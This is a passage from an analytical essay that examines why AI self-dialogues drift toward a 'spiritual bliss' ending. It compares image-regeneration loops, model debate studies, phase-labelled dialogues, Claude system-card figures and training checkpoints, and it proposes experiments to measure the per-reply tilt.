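The two results conflict less than they seem to. If every chain settled into one of 12 equally common motifs, only one in 12 pairs of chains would share a motif. On Conde and colleagues' similarity scale, two nearly identical pictures scored 0.51 and two unrelated ones 0.20, so this much convergence would raise the average similarity between chains by less than 0.03, which their comparison could easily have missed. The comparison within chains is better evidence against settling, but it covers only 40 rounds. Many chains stayed with one subject for a while. One produced churches from round 18 to 31, switched to a more futuristic style for a round, and then returned to churches.

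The most striking chain in the 2024 study began with a child holding a frisbee on a beach. The child was gone by round 5, and the sky was multicoloured by round 7. By round 10, people in long cloaks stood in groups under glowing shapes. GPT-4o described the round 19 picture as a mandala among planets and galaxies, with robed figures below and a sense of unity between heaven and earth. This looks remarkably like the spiritual bliss state, although the loop involved no conversation. However, the main runs used DALL-E's default "vivid" setting, which OpenAI openly designed to produce hyper-real and dramatic images, and this may account for some of the escalation.

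A third study shows how a description can lose details of the starting image in a single step. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) started with photographs of people showing emotions or doing everyday activities. A version of LLaVA described the emotion or activity in 50 to 60 words, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a new picture from the description. The people in the new pictures tended to look younger and, mainly when the subject was an emotion, more often female.

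The descriptions rarely mentioned age, gender or ethnicity, and mostly referred to "the person" or "they". The image model had to fill in these details, much as a learner who hears an ambiguous utterance falls back on the prior. In test runs, further rounds changed little, so Dogan and colleagues used one round per photograph in their large experiments. The first description had already removed most of the information that could have limited the bias, so the bias appeared in the first round instead of building up over several. A LLaVA model also judged the ages and genders, so its errors may have affected the size of the shift.

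### When people ask for more

Unlike in the image loops described so far, people deliberately ask for escalation in the "make it more" game, which spread in 2023. A player asks ChatGPT for a picture and then keeps asking for more of some quality, such as a more Swiss scene or a bigger water bottle. The pictures tend to become cosmic, and Know Your Meme quotes a Reddit user's joke that the game always ends in outer space.

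The player supplies the bias at every turn, so the game can't show that models escalate by themselves, but it may help explain where escalation leads. Once a bottle is too big for a kitchen, later pictures need larger settings, and the largest is the universe. If very different qualities all end in space, we can infer little from the ending about which quality was growing. That would make Sam Bowman's version of accumulation more plausible, since growing warmth could then end in talk of cosmic unity just as growing profundity would.

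The evidence for this is thin, consisting of jokes and examples that people found worth posting. The beach scene that became a mandala also came from DALL-E, so the cosmic endings may be specific to that model. The examples also don't explain the silence.

Still, the copies in a self-dialogue may in effect be asking each other for more. A friendly reply usually picks up what the other speaker said and takes it a little further, as in the middle of Anthropic's sample dialogue, so an enthusiastic message may work as an invitation to be more enthusiastic. Researchers could test this by having one speaker respond politely without building on anything the other says.

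### How closely do image loops resemble dialogue?

The loops differ from self-dialogue in ways that affect what we can learn from them.

| | Exact copying | Describing and redrawing | "Make it more" | Self-dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main input at each step | Last picture | Last picture or description | Last picture and a request for more | All messages so far |
| Task | Change nothing | Describe, then draw | Exaggerate one quality | Reply |
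| What gets lost | Fine detail, accurate colour | Whatever the description omits | Ordinary scale and setting | No text, but the opening's share of it shrinks |
| Common ending | Tint, noise or distortion | Generic scene | Cosmic scene | Depends on the model; bliss for Opus 4 |

Having the full transcript may slow a self-dialogue's drift less than one would expect. When Tang and colleagues had Nano Banana Pro add objects to a picture in a single session, with the earlier, cleaner versions available, the picture degraded in much the same way as before. Earlier versions don't help if the model works mostly from the latest one. The copies in a self-dialogue have even less reason to return to their first messages, since nobody has told them that those were the right ones.

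When the task is to copy an image exactly, every change is a mistake, but a reply is supposed to differ from the message it answers. Text is also much easier to copy. Language Log's *Replicate evolve the image…* (2025), which discusses the Dwayne Johnson chain, raises the question of why nobody seems to do the same with text. One reader compared the image chain to photocopies of photocopies, which get blurrier each time, while digital text doesn't. A language model can repeat a sentence perfectly, so a colour shift has no real counterpart in conversation. If Claude's replies drift toward bliss, the drift comes from the content it generates, not from copying errors.

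An image loop loses information about the opening because the image model sees only a description of the previous picture, never the picture itself. A self-dialogue doesn't lose information this way, so if forgetting were the main cause of its ending, it should settle more slowly than an image loop. Yet most Opus 4 dialogues reached cosmic unity within 30 turns, while Hintze's image chains often took around 100 rounds to settle. A turn of dialogue isn't equivalent to a round of drawing, but the difference in speed suggests that something besides the fading of the opening also drives the dialogues.

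Dialogues that end in bliss share something with both kinds of image loop. Their tone becomes extreme, as the caricatures do, while much of their content becomes more conventional. "Namaste", "all is one" and the folded-hands emoji are stock expressions in spiritual writing, much as a stormy lighthouse is a stock image in photography.

Exact copying shows that small errors build up when each step starts from the last, including errors that are hard to see in a single copy. It gives much less support to the part of Alexander's analogy that concerns preferences, since the best-measured errors are tints and noise that affect trees and buildings too. The tint that fades toward black and the loop that always turns purple also both behave like defaults that lie at an extreme.

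The image loops also offer slight support for the idea that drift happens in stages. The reader who looped the tree picture noticed that it started to go black at about the time it stopped looking like a tree, and Dwayne Johnson's face became distorted before the chain turned to abstract art. In both cases, gradual change may have made the subject unrecognizable, after which the model treated the picture as something else. A conversation could change course in the same way once its original topic was exhausted, but two anecdotes aren't enough to show that this happens.

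Describing and redrawing mostly supports the default account, and it is the closer match to dialogue in one important way, because each step passes on a message that a model composed. But those loops end in generic images because they discard information, which a self-dialogue keeps. Image loops therefore make both accumulation and a default plausible explanations of the bliss state, but they don't show that Claude's replies have the bias that accumulation requires, or that the openings of its dialogues stop influencing later turns, as the default account requires.

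## Does the drift build up from turn to turn?

Researchers need to follow dialogues turn by turn to find out whether Claude's replies have the bias needed for drift to build up. Two studies from 2026 come closest to doing this. In one, models debated controversial topics, and in the other they could talk about anything.

### Is the tilt small?

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called the bias behind the image loops "near imperceptible in an ordinary generation" and described Claude's spiritual bias as similarly slight. The Opus 4 dialogues make the second claim doubtful, at least for the choice of topic, because the copies often began to examine their own experience within a couple of turns.

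Other models also take a big first step. Lopez-Sola and colleagues published excerpts from one sample dialogue for each of six models, all starting from "Hello!". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that there was something fascinating about two AI agents meeting, "free to explore whatever emerges between us". Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made a similar remark, and its partner compared them to two facing mirrors. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote that "a rising tide of entropy hums through every star". These three dialogues all ended in bliss. GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3 said hello and asked what the other speaker wanted to talk about, and their dialogues didn't end in bliss. But Qwen3 235B also began with small talk and still reached bliss, so a dialogue can get there without a big first step.

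The opening instructions probably cause part of this step. They told both speakers that they were AI agents and invited them to pursue whatever emerged naturally, so Sonnet's remark partly repeats them. A reader of *models have some pretty funny attractor states* similarly wondered whether the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 had really used the stated prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", because the copies seemed to know immediately that they were two AIs. Still, GPT-4.1 nano and Grok received the same instructions as Sonnet and responded with ordinary greetings, so the models already differ in the first reply.

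A defender of accumulation can answer that the tilt depends on context. It may be tiny when a user asks about flatworms and much larger when two AIs have nothing to do. Anthropic's figures for Opus 4 fit this. If a conversation has the same chance of entering the spiritual theme at every turn, that chance must be at least 2.3% for more than half of the open-ended dialogues to get there by turn 30, but only about 0.3% for 13% of the audits to get there by turn 50. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but differences in definition are unlikely to explain a gap of about eight times.

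This answer is plausible, but it makes Alexander's account less appealing. The account was attractive because a bias nobody notices in ordinary replies could explain an extreme ending. If the bias is large whenever two AIs talk freely, a single free reply should already reveal it, and repetition explains less of the ending. In the worked example, a dialogue with full carry-over and a tilt of 2 needs 45 turns to get from 0 to 90. If the first reply takes it to 30, it needs only 30 more turns.

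But the subject of the early messages changes much faster than their manner. Anthropic's summary of its tests, quoted by Daily Nous (2025), describes Claude's default position on its own consciousness as "nuanced uncertainty", which is very different from claiming that all is one. If anything builds up slowly in these dialogues, it is more likely to be the manner.

### Twenty-turn debates

The design of Ko and Geiping's study makes it better at measuring manner than subject. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, including zoos, the death penalty, free college and Pokémon GO. The instructions placed both speakers in an online discussion forum, one in favour and the other against. Each debate opened with a neutral question and ran for 20 turns. Ko and Geiping compare the two speakers' replies within the same turn, so a turn seems to mean one reply from each side, or 40 replies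 per debate.

The two speakers were instances of the same model in self-play and different models in mixed play. The main comparison covers seven models. An eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, debated only itself, and for only 10 turns because of its cost.

A program converted each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. On its own, this would mostly sort the replies by topic, with the zoo debates in one place and the death penalty debates in another. To prevent that, Ko and Geiping subtracted the average embedding of all replies on the same topic:

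*x* = *e* − *m*

Here *e* is the embedding of a reply and *m* is the average for its topic. The result, *x*, shows how a reply differs from other replies on that topic. Two of Claude Haiku's debates can therefore end at the same *x* even if one is still about zoos and the other about the death penalty.

This limits what we can learn about bliss from the study. The Opus 4 dialogues ended on the same subject, whereas Ko and Geiping tested whether a model's debates end in the same style. If one model had drifted to the subject of consciousness in every debate, the subtraction wouldn't have hidden it, but the measure couldn't have distinguished the change of subject from a distinctive style.

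On average, the models' replies started in the same region and gradually moved apart, and each model ended in a region of its own. To check how distinct these regions are, Ko and Geiping calculated a basin separation score from the final replies in self-play:

*S* = *d*² / *W*

*W* measures the spread of a model's final replies as their average squared distance from their centre. *d*² is the average squared distance between those replies and the final replies of the most similar other model. The scores range from 1.50 for Nemotron, a small Nvidia model, to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping interpret any score above 1 as separation.

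That threshold is too low, because the score can't fall to 1 or below unless the other model's replies are all identical and share the same centre. The average squared distance between two groups is the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. Two models with exactly the same distribution of endings would score 2. The published figures allow us to split each score into its parts:

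| Model | Score | From its own spread | From the other model's spread | From the distance between centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 1 | 1.99 | 1.09 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1 | 0.24 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

Only the last column shows that models end in different places. With one ending per topic for each model, chance would add about 0.1 to the scores in that column, so the differences are real. But they are smaller than they look from the scores. A typical Nemotron ending is about twice as far from the centre of Nemotron's endings as the centre of Gemini Flash's endings is.

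A model's debates also didn't always become more alike as they went on. Between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics shrank by up to 40% for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5. It grew for the other five, reaching about 1.5 times its original size for Claude Haiku and 2.6 times for Claude Opus. Most of these models therefore settled into a broad range of endings, if they settled at all. They could still have a default, since the first replies all answered similar questions and may have been unusually alike.

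Two checks make it unlikely that the set-up caused the differences between models. Ko and Geiping repeated the self-play debates with both speakers in the neutral role of "discussant", and the models still moved apart. They also ran some of the original debates three times with different random seeds, and the repeats ended in similar regions.

### When different models meet

The mixed pairs show how much a speaker's ending depends on its partner. Ko and Geiping measured this as partnerward pull:

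*α* = (*m* − *s*ₐ) · (*s*ᵦ − *s*ₐ) / |*s*ᵦ − *s*ₐ|²

Here *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ are the two models' self-play endings on the same topic, and *m* is the first model's ending when it debates the second. A pull of 0 means the first model moved no closer to its partner's usual ending, and a pull of 1 means it moved all the way to it.

Claude Haiku moved the least, with an average pull of 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, with 0.665. But GPT-4.1 nano had only one partner, GPT-4o mini, so its figure may reflect that pairing more than a general tendency to be pulled. Across all pairs, the two models' endings were about 24% closer together than in self-play. A few pairs barely converged, and Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart.

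The formula also probably overestimates pull. If a model's self-play happened to end unusually far from its partner's, a second run would probably end closer even if the partner had no influence, and the formula would count the difference as pull. The transfer of particular habits is better evidence of influence. A judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored how much of each reply was commentary on the conversation itself. For Claude Haiku, this share rose from about 7% early in a debate to 48% late, and its partners' share was about 15 percentage points higher than in their own self-play.

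One debate about banning phones in schools shows how the habit spreads. Claude Haiku asked whether the two speakers had tested their consensus or were just reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight", and the two increasingly discussed their own conversation. Claude Haiku had pointed out the process Alexander describes, but the speakers simply agreed about that too.

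The equation from the worked example suggests why one model might dominate another. Suppose two models with different resting levels in self-play take turns, and model A carries over 80% of the last score while model B carries over 95%. In the long run, A moves 17% of the way to B's level, and B moves 79% of the way to A's. The model that carries over less has a stronger pull back to its own resting level, so it moves less and shifts its partner more. On this reading, Claude Haiku 4.5 has a strong pull toward its own manner. That might explain why it was one of the models that mostly stayed out of bliss when Lopez-Sola and colleagues let it talk to itself, though a different default would also explain it.

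### Warmer, but not more extreme

The debates became friendlier over time. This table shows the judge's average scores, on a scale from −1 to 1 for agreement and from 0 to 1 for the others.

| Trait | First turns | Last turns |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the previous message | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Positivity | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Negativity | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Hedging | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Rebuttal | 0.16 | 0.06 |

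The rise in positivity is the closest measurement we have of the tilt. Positivity rises by 0.32 over about 18 turns, or about 0.9 points per reply on a 100-point scale if each turn contains two replies. Nobody would notice a change that small in a single reply, so a small tilt can accompany a large change over a whole conversation, as Alexander's account requires.

But the first and last few turns don't show how the debates changed in between. The increase might be steady, or most of it might come when the speakers suddenly stop arguing halfway through. The design also assigned the speakers opposite sides, so part of the change may be two agreeable assistants dropping a role that doesn't fit their usual behavior. If so, that part is a return to their usual friendliness and should stop once they reach it.

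Positivity rose by 0.36 for Gemini Flash Lite and by 0.16 for Claude Haiku, but fell slightly for Nemotron. These differences between models are further evidence that any tilt comes from a model's training.

One of the candidates suggested in the LessWrong essay is that speakers grow steadily more confident. Speakers did hedge much less, but the judge's score for how firmly they committed to their claims also fell for four of the six models in the published breakdown. The drop in hedging may have more to do with agreement than with confidence, since people who agree about everything have less need to hedge.

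Opinions followed a different pattern from tone. After each turn, the models rated six statements about the topic on a scale from 1 to 5, with the whole conversation in view. When neither speaker had an assigned side, each model's ratings settled at their own level. Grok leaned toward support, and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint. The models did not push their initial leanings to either end of the scale.

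This is good evidence that a leaning doesn't have to build up just because a model keeps reading its own words. Alexander could reply that political opinions are a special case, since companies train their models to stay balanced on controversial topics, and this would pull opinions back toward the middle in a way that may not apply to warmth. That is a reasonable reply, but it means that whether a leaning builds up depends on how strong the pull is, which may differ for every property of a conversation.

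When two different models argued, opinions didn't follow one pattern either. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to soften toward the midpoint from either side. Some GPT speakers switched from opposing to supporting, while Grok held firmly to its support. Simple averaging between two speakers can't explain all of these results.

The vocabulary narrowed as well. Ko and Geiping found that the entropy of the words in each reply, which is high when a reply uses many different words evenly, fell steadily over the debate. Some of that fall could come from shorter replies, since a ten-word message can't have an entropy above about 3.3 bits. But the replies also shared more of their wording with earlier ones. On a common measure of overlap, where 1 means identical wording, scores for GPT, Gemini and Nemotron levelled off at about 0.67 to 0.85, while those for Claude and Grok rose only from about 0.13 to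 0.2.

The meaning of the replies didn't narrow in the same way. In several cases, successive replies became less similar in meaning, and the conversations kept moving further from the opening topic until the end. A dialogue that had settled completely would stop moving away from its starting point, so 20 turns may be too few for a dialogue to settle. By then, though, the speakers in GPT-4o mini's debate about medical marijuana had clearly run out of material and kept calling each other's commitment "commendable".

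Claude Opus 4.5 produced the most bliss-like ending. In the debate that Ko and Geiping excerpt, it began by saying that its partner was making it refine its position. Near the end, the messages were lines like "Stillness shared" and "Here." This debate was half as long as the others, so this style can emerge quickly, even from an argument.

### Sixty messages and six phases

Lopez-Sola and colleagues studied the setting in which the bliss state first appeared. They ran five open-ended dialogues of 60 messages with each of seven models, and a judge model assigned each conversation to one of six phases, which they adapted from a project by Recursive Labs:

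1. ordinary, task-oriented exchanges
2. reflection on the conversation itself
3. philosophy
4. gratitude
5. spiritual or meditative language
6. symbols, emoji and very short messages

The last two phases count as bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned each finished dialogue a single phase. Claude Haiku 4.5 traced changes over time by judging 14-message windows, each starting two messages after the previous one.

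Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the bliss phases within the first 30 messages and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 remained mostly in earlier phases. In the set without Claude Haiku, however, 21 of 30 dialogues counted as bliss and the first four models contributed only 20 dialogues, so at least one bliss dialogue came from GPT-4.1 nano or Grok.

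Whether dialogues stay in bliss is as informative as whether they reach it. If the 20 dialogues from the four bliss models each spent about 30 messages in the bliss phases without a lasting return, that makes about 600 messages with no exit. The chance of leaving would then probably be below 0.5% per message. The two-state example uses 0.5%, but a chance of zero would fit just as well.

Some of the models that avoided bliss didn't settle into anything else. In its sample dialogue, GPT-4.1 nano turned a poem into a myth about a "First Weaver" and ended with instructions for making a PDF. Grok's dialogue became a courtroom saga about a flood, and Grok announced the next filing or hearing in each message. These two models' dialogues differed from run to run, whereas repeated dialogues with most of the other models were very similar.

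Lopez-Sola and colleagues also plotted the phase's rate of change against the current phase. In the bliss models, the change slowed to zero in phases 5 and 6, which they interpret as convergence on a stable point. The other models' dialogues kept moving among the earlier phases. But the scale ends at 6, so a dialogue that climbed at a constant rate would also stop rising there, even without a restoring pull, just as the scores in the worked example stop at 100. The plot would be stronger evidence of convergence if the bliss models had settled at phase 4, below the top of the scale.

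There is also evidence of phases in Claude Opus 4's dialogues. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 manuscript by Julian Michels, *"Spiritual Bliss" in Claude 4*, as a quantitative analysis that found a consistent progression through phases in Anthropic's transcripts. Lopez-Sola and colleagues cite it for the same finding. This finding supports Kyle Fish's description of phase changes, but the shifts between phases could be either gradual or abrupt.

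### What the shape of the curve would mean

If researchers could plot the theme's strength at every turn of a single dialogue, the shape of the curve would help them distinguish between the three accounts. But each shape also has a less interesting explanation.

| Shape | Most direct interpretation | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight rise | Each reply adds the same amount | An average of many dialogues that jump at different times |
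| Accelerating rise | Each reply exaggerates the last one | A judge that is more sensitive to strong language |
| Rise that levels off | A restoring pull balances the tilt | The top of the scale |
| Steps | The dialogue moves from one stage to another | A judge that can choose only a few categories |

The last row is a particular problem for the phase data. Suppose a theme rises steadily from 0 to 100 over 60 messages, and a judge divides the scale into six equal phases. The judge will report a step up every ten messages and no change in between, solely because of the categories.

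The actual definitions make steps even more likely. The share of content about the conversation itself is less than 5% in phase 1, 25 to 40% in phase 2, and 60 to 75% in phase 3. Levels such as 15% and 50% belong to no phase, so when a dialogue rises smoothly through them, the judge has to round up or down to the nearest phase.

The categories may also influence the order, because the judge's instructions describe the bliss attractor as a documented pattern and list its six phases in sequence. But the judge receives only 14 messages at a time, so it can't assign a higher phase just because a window comes later. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also noticed that short, repetitive farewells can look like phase 6, so they accepted that phase only if at least four consecutive windows before the final run of identical messages had reached phase 4 or above. This rule is a sensible way to exclude ordinary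 goodbyes, but it also means that a dialogue that jumps from small talk straight to one endlessly repeated symbol gets an earlier phase, while a jump to varied symbolic messages can still count as phase 6.

Some dialogues fit none of the categories. The judge put Grok's courtroom saga in phase 1, "initialization", although it had gone on for dozens of messages and was about as far from a normal greeting as the mantras are. GPT-4.1 nano's dialogue ended in phase 4, "gratitude", although the speakers were discussing table formatting. The scale only measures progress toward bliss, so a model that drifts somewhere else can seem to have hardly drifted.

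Besides creating steps in a smooth dialogue, this method can make a sudden change look gradual because it uses sliding windows. If a dialogue jumps from small talk to spiritual language between two messages, the next six windows contain some of each. The judge may label some of these mixed windows as philosophy and others as gratitude, and the results will then show two intermediate phases that never happened.

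Lopez-Sola and colleagues also analyzed the dialogues without using the categories. They converted every message into an embedding of 384 numbers and looked for the directions in which the messages varied most. Position along the first direction changed with time, and position along the second mostly reflected which model was speaking and whether the dialogue ended in bliss. But these two directions account for only about 16% of the variation between messages, and the published paths average several turns together. The paths show that dialogues move from one region to another, but not whether they move at a steady pace.

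### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured the average change that one reply makes at each level of the theme, which the accumulation account depends on. Dongre and colleagues came close when they estimated how models' drift from a task changes from one turn to the next. But random variation could also explain the low carry-over they found from one turn to the next, and the result for GPT-4.1 strengthens this doubt. GPT-4.1 was the standard for measuring drift, so it had little drift of its own to correct, yet its estimated carry-over was about 0.04, as close to zero as that of Llama 3.1 70B.

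Scoring errors cause a similar problem for any study of finished transcripts. If a dialogue has full carry-over but a tenth of the variation in its scores comes from the judge's mistakes, the estimated carry-over will be about 0.9 instead of 1. In the worked example, a dialogue with a carry-over of 1 climbs to bliss, while one with 0.9 levels off at slightly warm. A good estimate therefore needs a very reliable judge or many scores for each message.

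Researchers can get around this with an experiment. They would stop a real self-dialogue at some point and write several versions of the last message, from neutral to ecstatic, keeping everything before it fixed. The model would answer each version hundreds of times, and a judge would score the messages and replies on a continuous scale without knowing which were which. The average difference between a message and its replies is the tilt at that message's level.

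Repeating this with transcripts stopped at turn 4, turn 15 and turn 40 would separate the effect of the last message from the effect of the earlier transcript, which normal dialogues mix together. If an ecstatic message gets an ecstatic reply even at turn 4, the model is responding mostly to the last message. If it gets a polite but sober reply at turn 4 and an even more ecstatic one at turn 40, the earlier transcript matters more, and an equation based only on the last score can't describe the process.

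The three accounts predict different results. Under simple accumulation, the tilt should be positive and about the same size at every level of warmth. If the model has a default, replies to neutral messages should be warmer than those messages, replies to the most ecstatic ones should be calmer, and the average change should be zero at some level in between. Under the stage account, the size and perhaps the direction of the change should depend on how many turns have passed. For instance, the model might answer the same grateful message with several paragraphs at turn 4 and with a single line at turn 40.

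The number of replies matters because individual replies vary widely. If their standard deviation is 15 points, the average of 100 replies has a standard error of 1.5, which is too large to measure a tilt of 2 precisely. With 900 replies, the standard error falls to 0.5. Testing five versions of the message at three points in a dialogue would then require 13,500 replies per transcript, a large but manageable number for a program. The artificial messages are a bigger concern, because an ecstatic line in a sober conversation may confuse the model. Researchers could reduce this problem by using only messages the model produced when they resampled that turn, although few of those would be ecstatic early in a dialogue.

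## Why do different openings end in the same place?

If the effect of the starting point fades over time, a process should end in the same place wherever it starts. The shared ending of the Opus 4 dialogues is therefore evidence for a default only if the dialogues started in different places, and most of them didn't.

### How similar were the openings?

In 2025, Anthropic opened its Opus 4 dialogues with various invitations to do anything. A year later, it ran a similar experiment on several models for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 200 dialogues of 30 turns, which opened with different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Lopez-Sola and colleagues used a single instruction and the same "Hello!" for all their main dialogues.

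Paraphrases of one invitation can show that the result doesn't depend on the exact wording, but not where a dialogue about grief or tax law would end. One of Scott Alexander's readers made this objection and suggested starting from a variety of topics without telling the copies that they were talking to another AI.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues nevertheless argue that the bliss state comes from the dynamics of dialogue itself, because models reach it from different starting points. In their main dialogues, these starting points differ only in how each model answers the same greeting. Three of their seven models also mostly stayed out of the bliss state, which is hard to explain if dialogue alone leads to it.

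The endings were also less uniform than some summaries suggest. In Anthropic's 2025 results, 90 to 100% of Claude's dialogues turned to consciousness, but Anthropic wrote only that most had reached spiritual themes by turn 30. Ko and Geiping instead write that more than 90% went all the way from philosophy through gratitude to symbolic messages.

### One invitation, many models

In February 2026, a participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, ran the experiment in which GPT-5.2 drafted and redrafted systems. The experiment included self-dialogues with more than a dozen models. Each dialogue lasted 30 turns and used the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" and one of five openings. The openings barely differed, and included "You have complete freedom to discuss whatever you want" and "No constraints. What would you like to explore?"

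For most models, all five openings led to roughly the same ending, but the ending depended heavily on the model.

- **GPT-5.2 built procedures.** In one dialogue, the copies designed a "Growth Contract" for someone's career and revised it to version 3.1. Each asked the other for a job function to work with, until one pointed out that it didn't have a job.
- **Claude models discussed their own experience and then had trouble leaving.** Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 questioned each other's honesty about their inner lives, agreed that they had reached a natural end, and exchanged blank messages. One then remarked that the silence had become another loop.
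- **Grok 4.1 Fast drifted into techno-spiritual wordplay**, with phrases like "fractal-echo-twin" and "GOD-QUARKBIGBANGS".

The researcher then tried to move GPT-5.2 away from its usual ending by telling two copies to talk about climbing. Each copy asked what kind of climbing the other did and offered to tailor some advice. Next, they compared difficulty grades at different gyms and drafted lines a climber could use to defuse an argument about grades. By the end, they were sending each other "Different gym, different scale" word for word. The copies stayed on the subject throughout, but they treated it as a text to optimize.

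A second attempt used an instruction that prohibited nine things, including designing frameworks, numbering versions, writing code and discussing how AI systems think. Given an open invitation, the copies began with a thoughtful exchange about being busy but unsatisfied. By turn 22, they had built a branching decision system, and the last message was a set of rules for writing one rough paragraph. The instruction may have encouraged the behavior it prohibited, since it named each item and stayed in the model's input throughout.

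Combining the prohibitions with the climbing topic worked better. In three runs, GPT-5.2 stayed on climbing and avoided protocols, but it analysed slipping feet and failing grips as chains of cause and effect. The researcher had a friend who knew about climbing, and the friend said the dialogue sounded like people who had read a lot about climbing but never done it.

In another variation, one copy played a human user, which should have made the dialogue more like an ordinary chat. Grok's version started with help on a spreadsheet. Several turns later, the copies were writing in capitals about fantasy football, beer and video-game bosses. Claude's version also started with a spreadsheet. It ended with the copies exchanging hearts and the user closing the laptop.

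These variations suggest that an opening can change a dialogue's subject much more easily than its manner. One person read and described a handful of dialogues, so we can't estimate from them how often each ending occurs. But they do show that "the same place" can mean a shared manner, as it mostly did for GPT-5.2, or a shared manner and subject, as it did for Opus 4.

Pairing different models didn't prevent an extreme ending either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok invented a colour called "synchroil" and wrote vows to honour it. Sonnet eventually wrote that they were stuck in a pattern and might do better to stop. They finished by sending each other the same wave emoji.

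### The ending changes with training

The same researcher tested OLMo, a family of open models whose developer publishes checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. The checkpoints let the researcher keep the openings fixed while varying the training.

During supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate sample answers, two copies of the step 6,000 checkpoint ended up repeating the same two messages word for word, whatever the opening. They thanked each other and offered help. After the next stage, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, the dialogues included programming tutorials and fantasy stories. Early in reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, they covered physics, gene editing and glowing squid. By step 2,300, four of five dialogues had turned into quiet lines about waiting and listening.

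The finished OLMo models had no single end state. They discussed varied subjects, though some dialogues looped through reworded goodbyes. In one set of five dialogues, two ended meditatively, one in flattery, one in a substantive discussion and one in cultural material. With so few dialogues, the difference between four meditative endings and two could easily be chance. The complete lock-in at step 6,000 is harder to attribute to chance, and it shows that dialogues can share an ending simply because the model can only offer help.

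The researcher suspected that long self-dialogues take a model so far from its usual input that its assistant training stops having an effect and it behaves like the raw text predictor it was before. The OLMo results fit this only partly. Early fine-tuning checkpoints, which are closest to the raw model, more often repeated single words or fragments, while later ones repeated whole paragraphs. But exact loops didn't occur in every dialogue until step 6,000 of fine-tuning, and meditative endings became common even later, so a return to the raw model explains neither well.

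### Topics and endings by Claude model

Anthropic's 2026 results show similar changes between generations of Claude. Most of the figures below come from the card's text. The figures for Opus 4's topic and Haiku 4.5's end state come from *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, whose author apparently read them off the card's charts.

| Model | Most common topic | Reported end state |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Consciousness, 72% | No figure |
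| Opus 4 | Consciousness, about 35% | No figure |
| Opus 4.1 | Consciousness, no figure | Bliss, 32% |
| Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself, 50% | Single emoji, about 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | No figure | Single emoji, 66% |
| Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance, 46% | Single emoji, 57% |
| Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience, 50% | Circular talk about being unable to finish, 55% |

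The 35% figure for Opus 4 counts only dialogues whose main topic was consciousness, whereas the near-100% figure from 2025 counted any dialogue that touched on it. The 2026 analysis also treats uncertainty, introspection and the conversation itself as separate topics. The 2025 description would have covered much of these, since it included self-awareness and the nature of the copies' existence. Even so, 35% seems low given the card's statement that the earlier models gravitated "overwhelmingly" toward consciousness and experience, and a small error in reading the chart wouldn't explain the difference.

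Consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5% of dialogues for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview usually opened by asking the other copy what its experience was like and requesting an unrehearsed answer. The newer models still talk about themselves, but with more doubt and less celebration. They also use far fewer emoji. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 per dialogue, compared with 0.2 for Opus 4.5 and 37 for Mythos Preview.

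Anthropic reports that the bliss ending disappears from the 4.5 generation onward, yet Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached it. Different definitions probably explain most of this conflict. Anthropic's 2026 category covers long runs of capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also include meditative language and very short messages, so they count Sonnet 4.5's lines about gratitude and silence. Their dialogues were probably longer too, giving the state more time to develop.

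Anthropic's later system cards don't continue the series. Neither the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 nor the September card for the 5.1 versions lists a section on self-interactions in its contents.

The openings in this experiment were nearly the same for every model, so the differences between endings must come mostly from the models. Training could plausibly explain even which subject a model favours. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*, an online post, quotes a passage from the Mythos Preview card on the model's tendency to hedge about its own experience. Anthropic used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. The examples identified this way often came from data about Claude's character, specifically about uncertainty over whether models are conscious. This analysis covered questions about the model's experience,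 not self-dialogues, but the same uncertainty is the main topic of half of Mythos Preview's self-dialogues.

### Openings that really differed

Lopez-Sola and colleagues came closest to testing the opening itself. They kept DeepSeek V4 Flash's instruction, which promised complete freedom, and replaced "Hello!" with an arithmetic problem. All five dialogues that began with the greeting reached bliss, but none of the three that began with arithmetic did. If the first message made no difference, there would be a 1 in 56 chance that the three exceptions were exactly the arithmetic dialogues.

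A dialogue between tax accountants and another between tax accountants who helped clients evade taxes also did not reach bliss. Those two also had a different instruction, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of the first message. All of these results come from a single model, but they are the best evidence so far that a different subject can lead to a different ending, at least for 60 messages.

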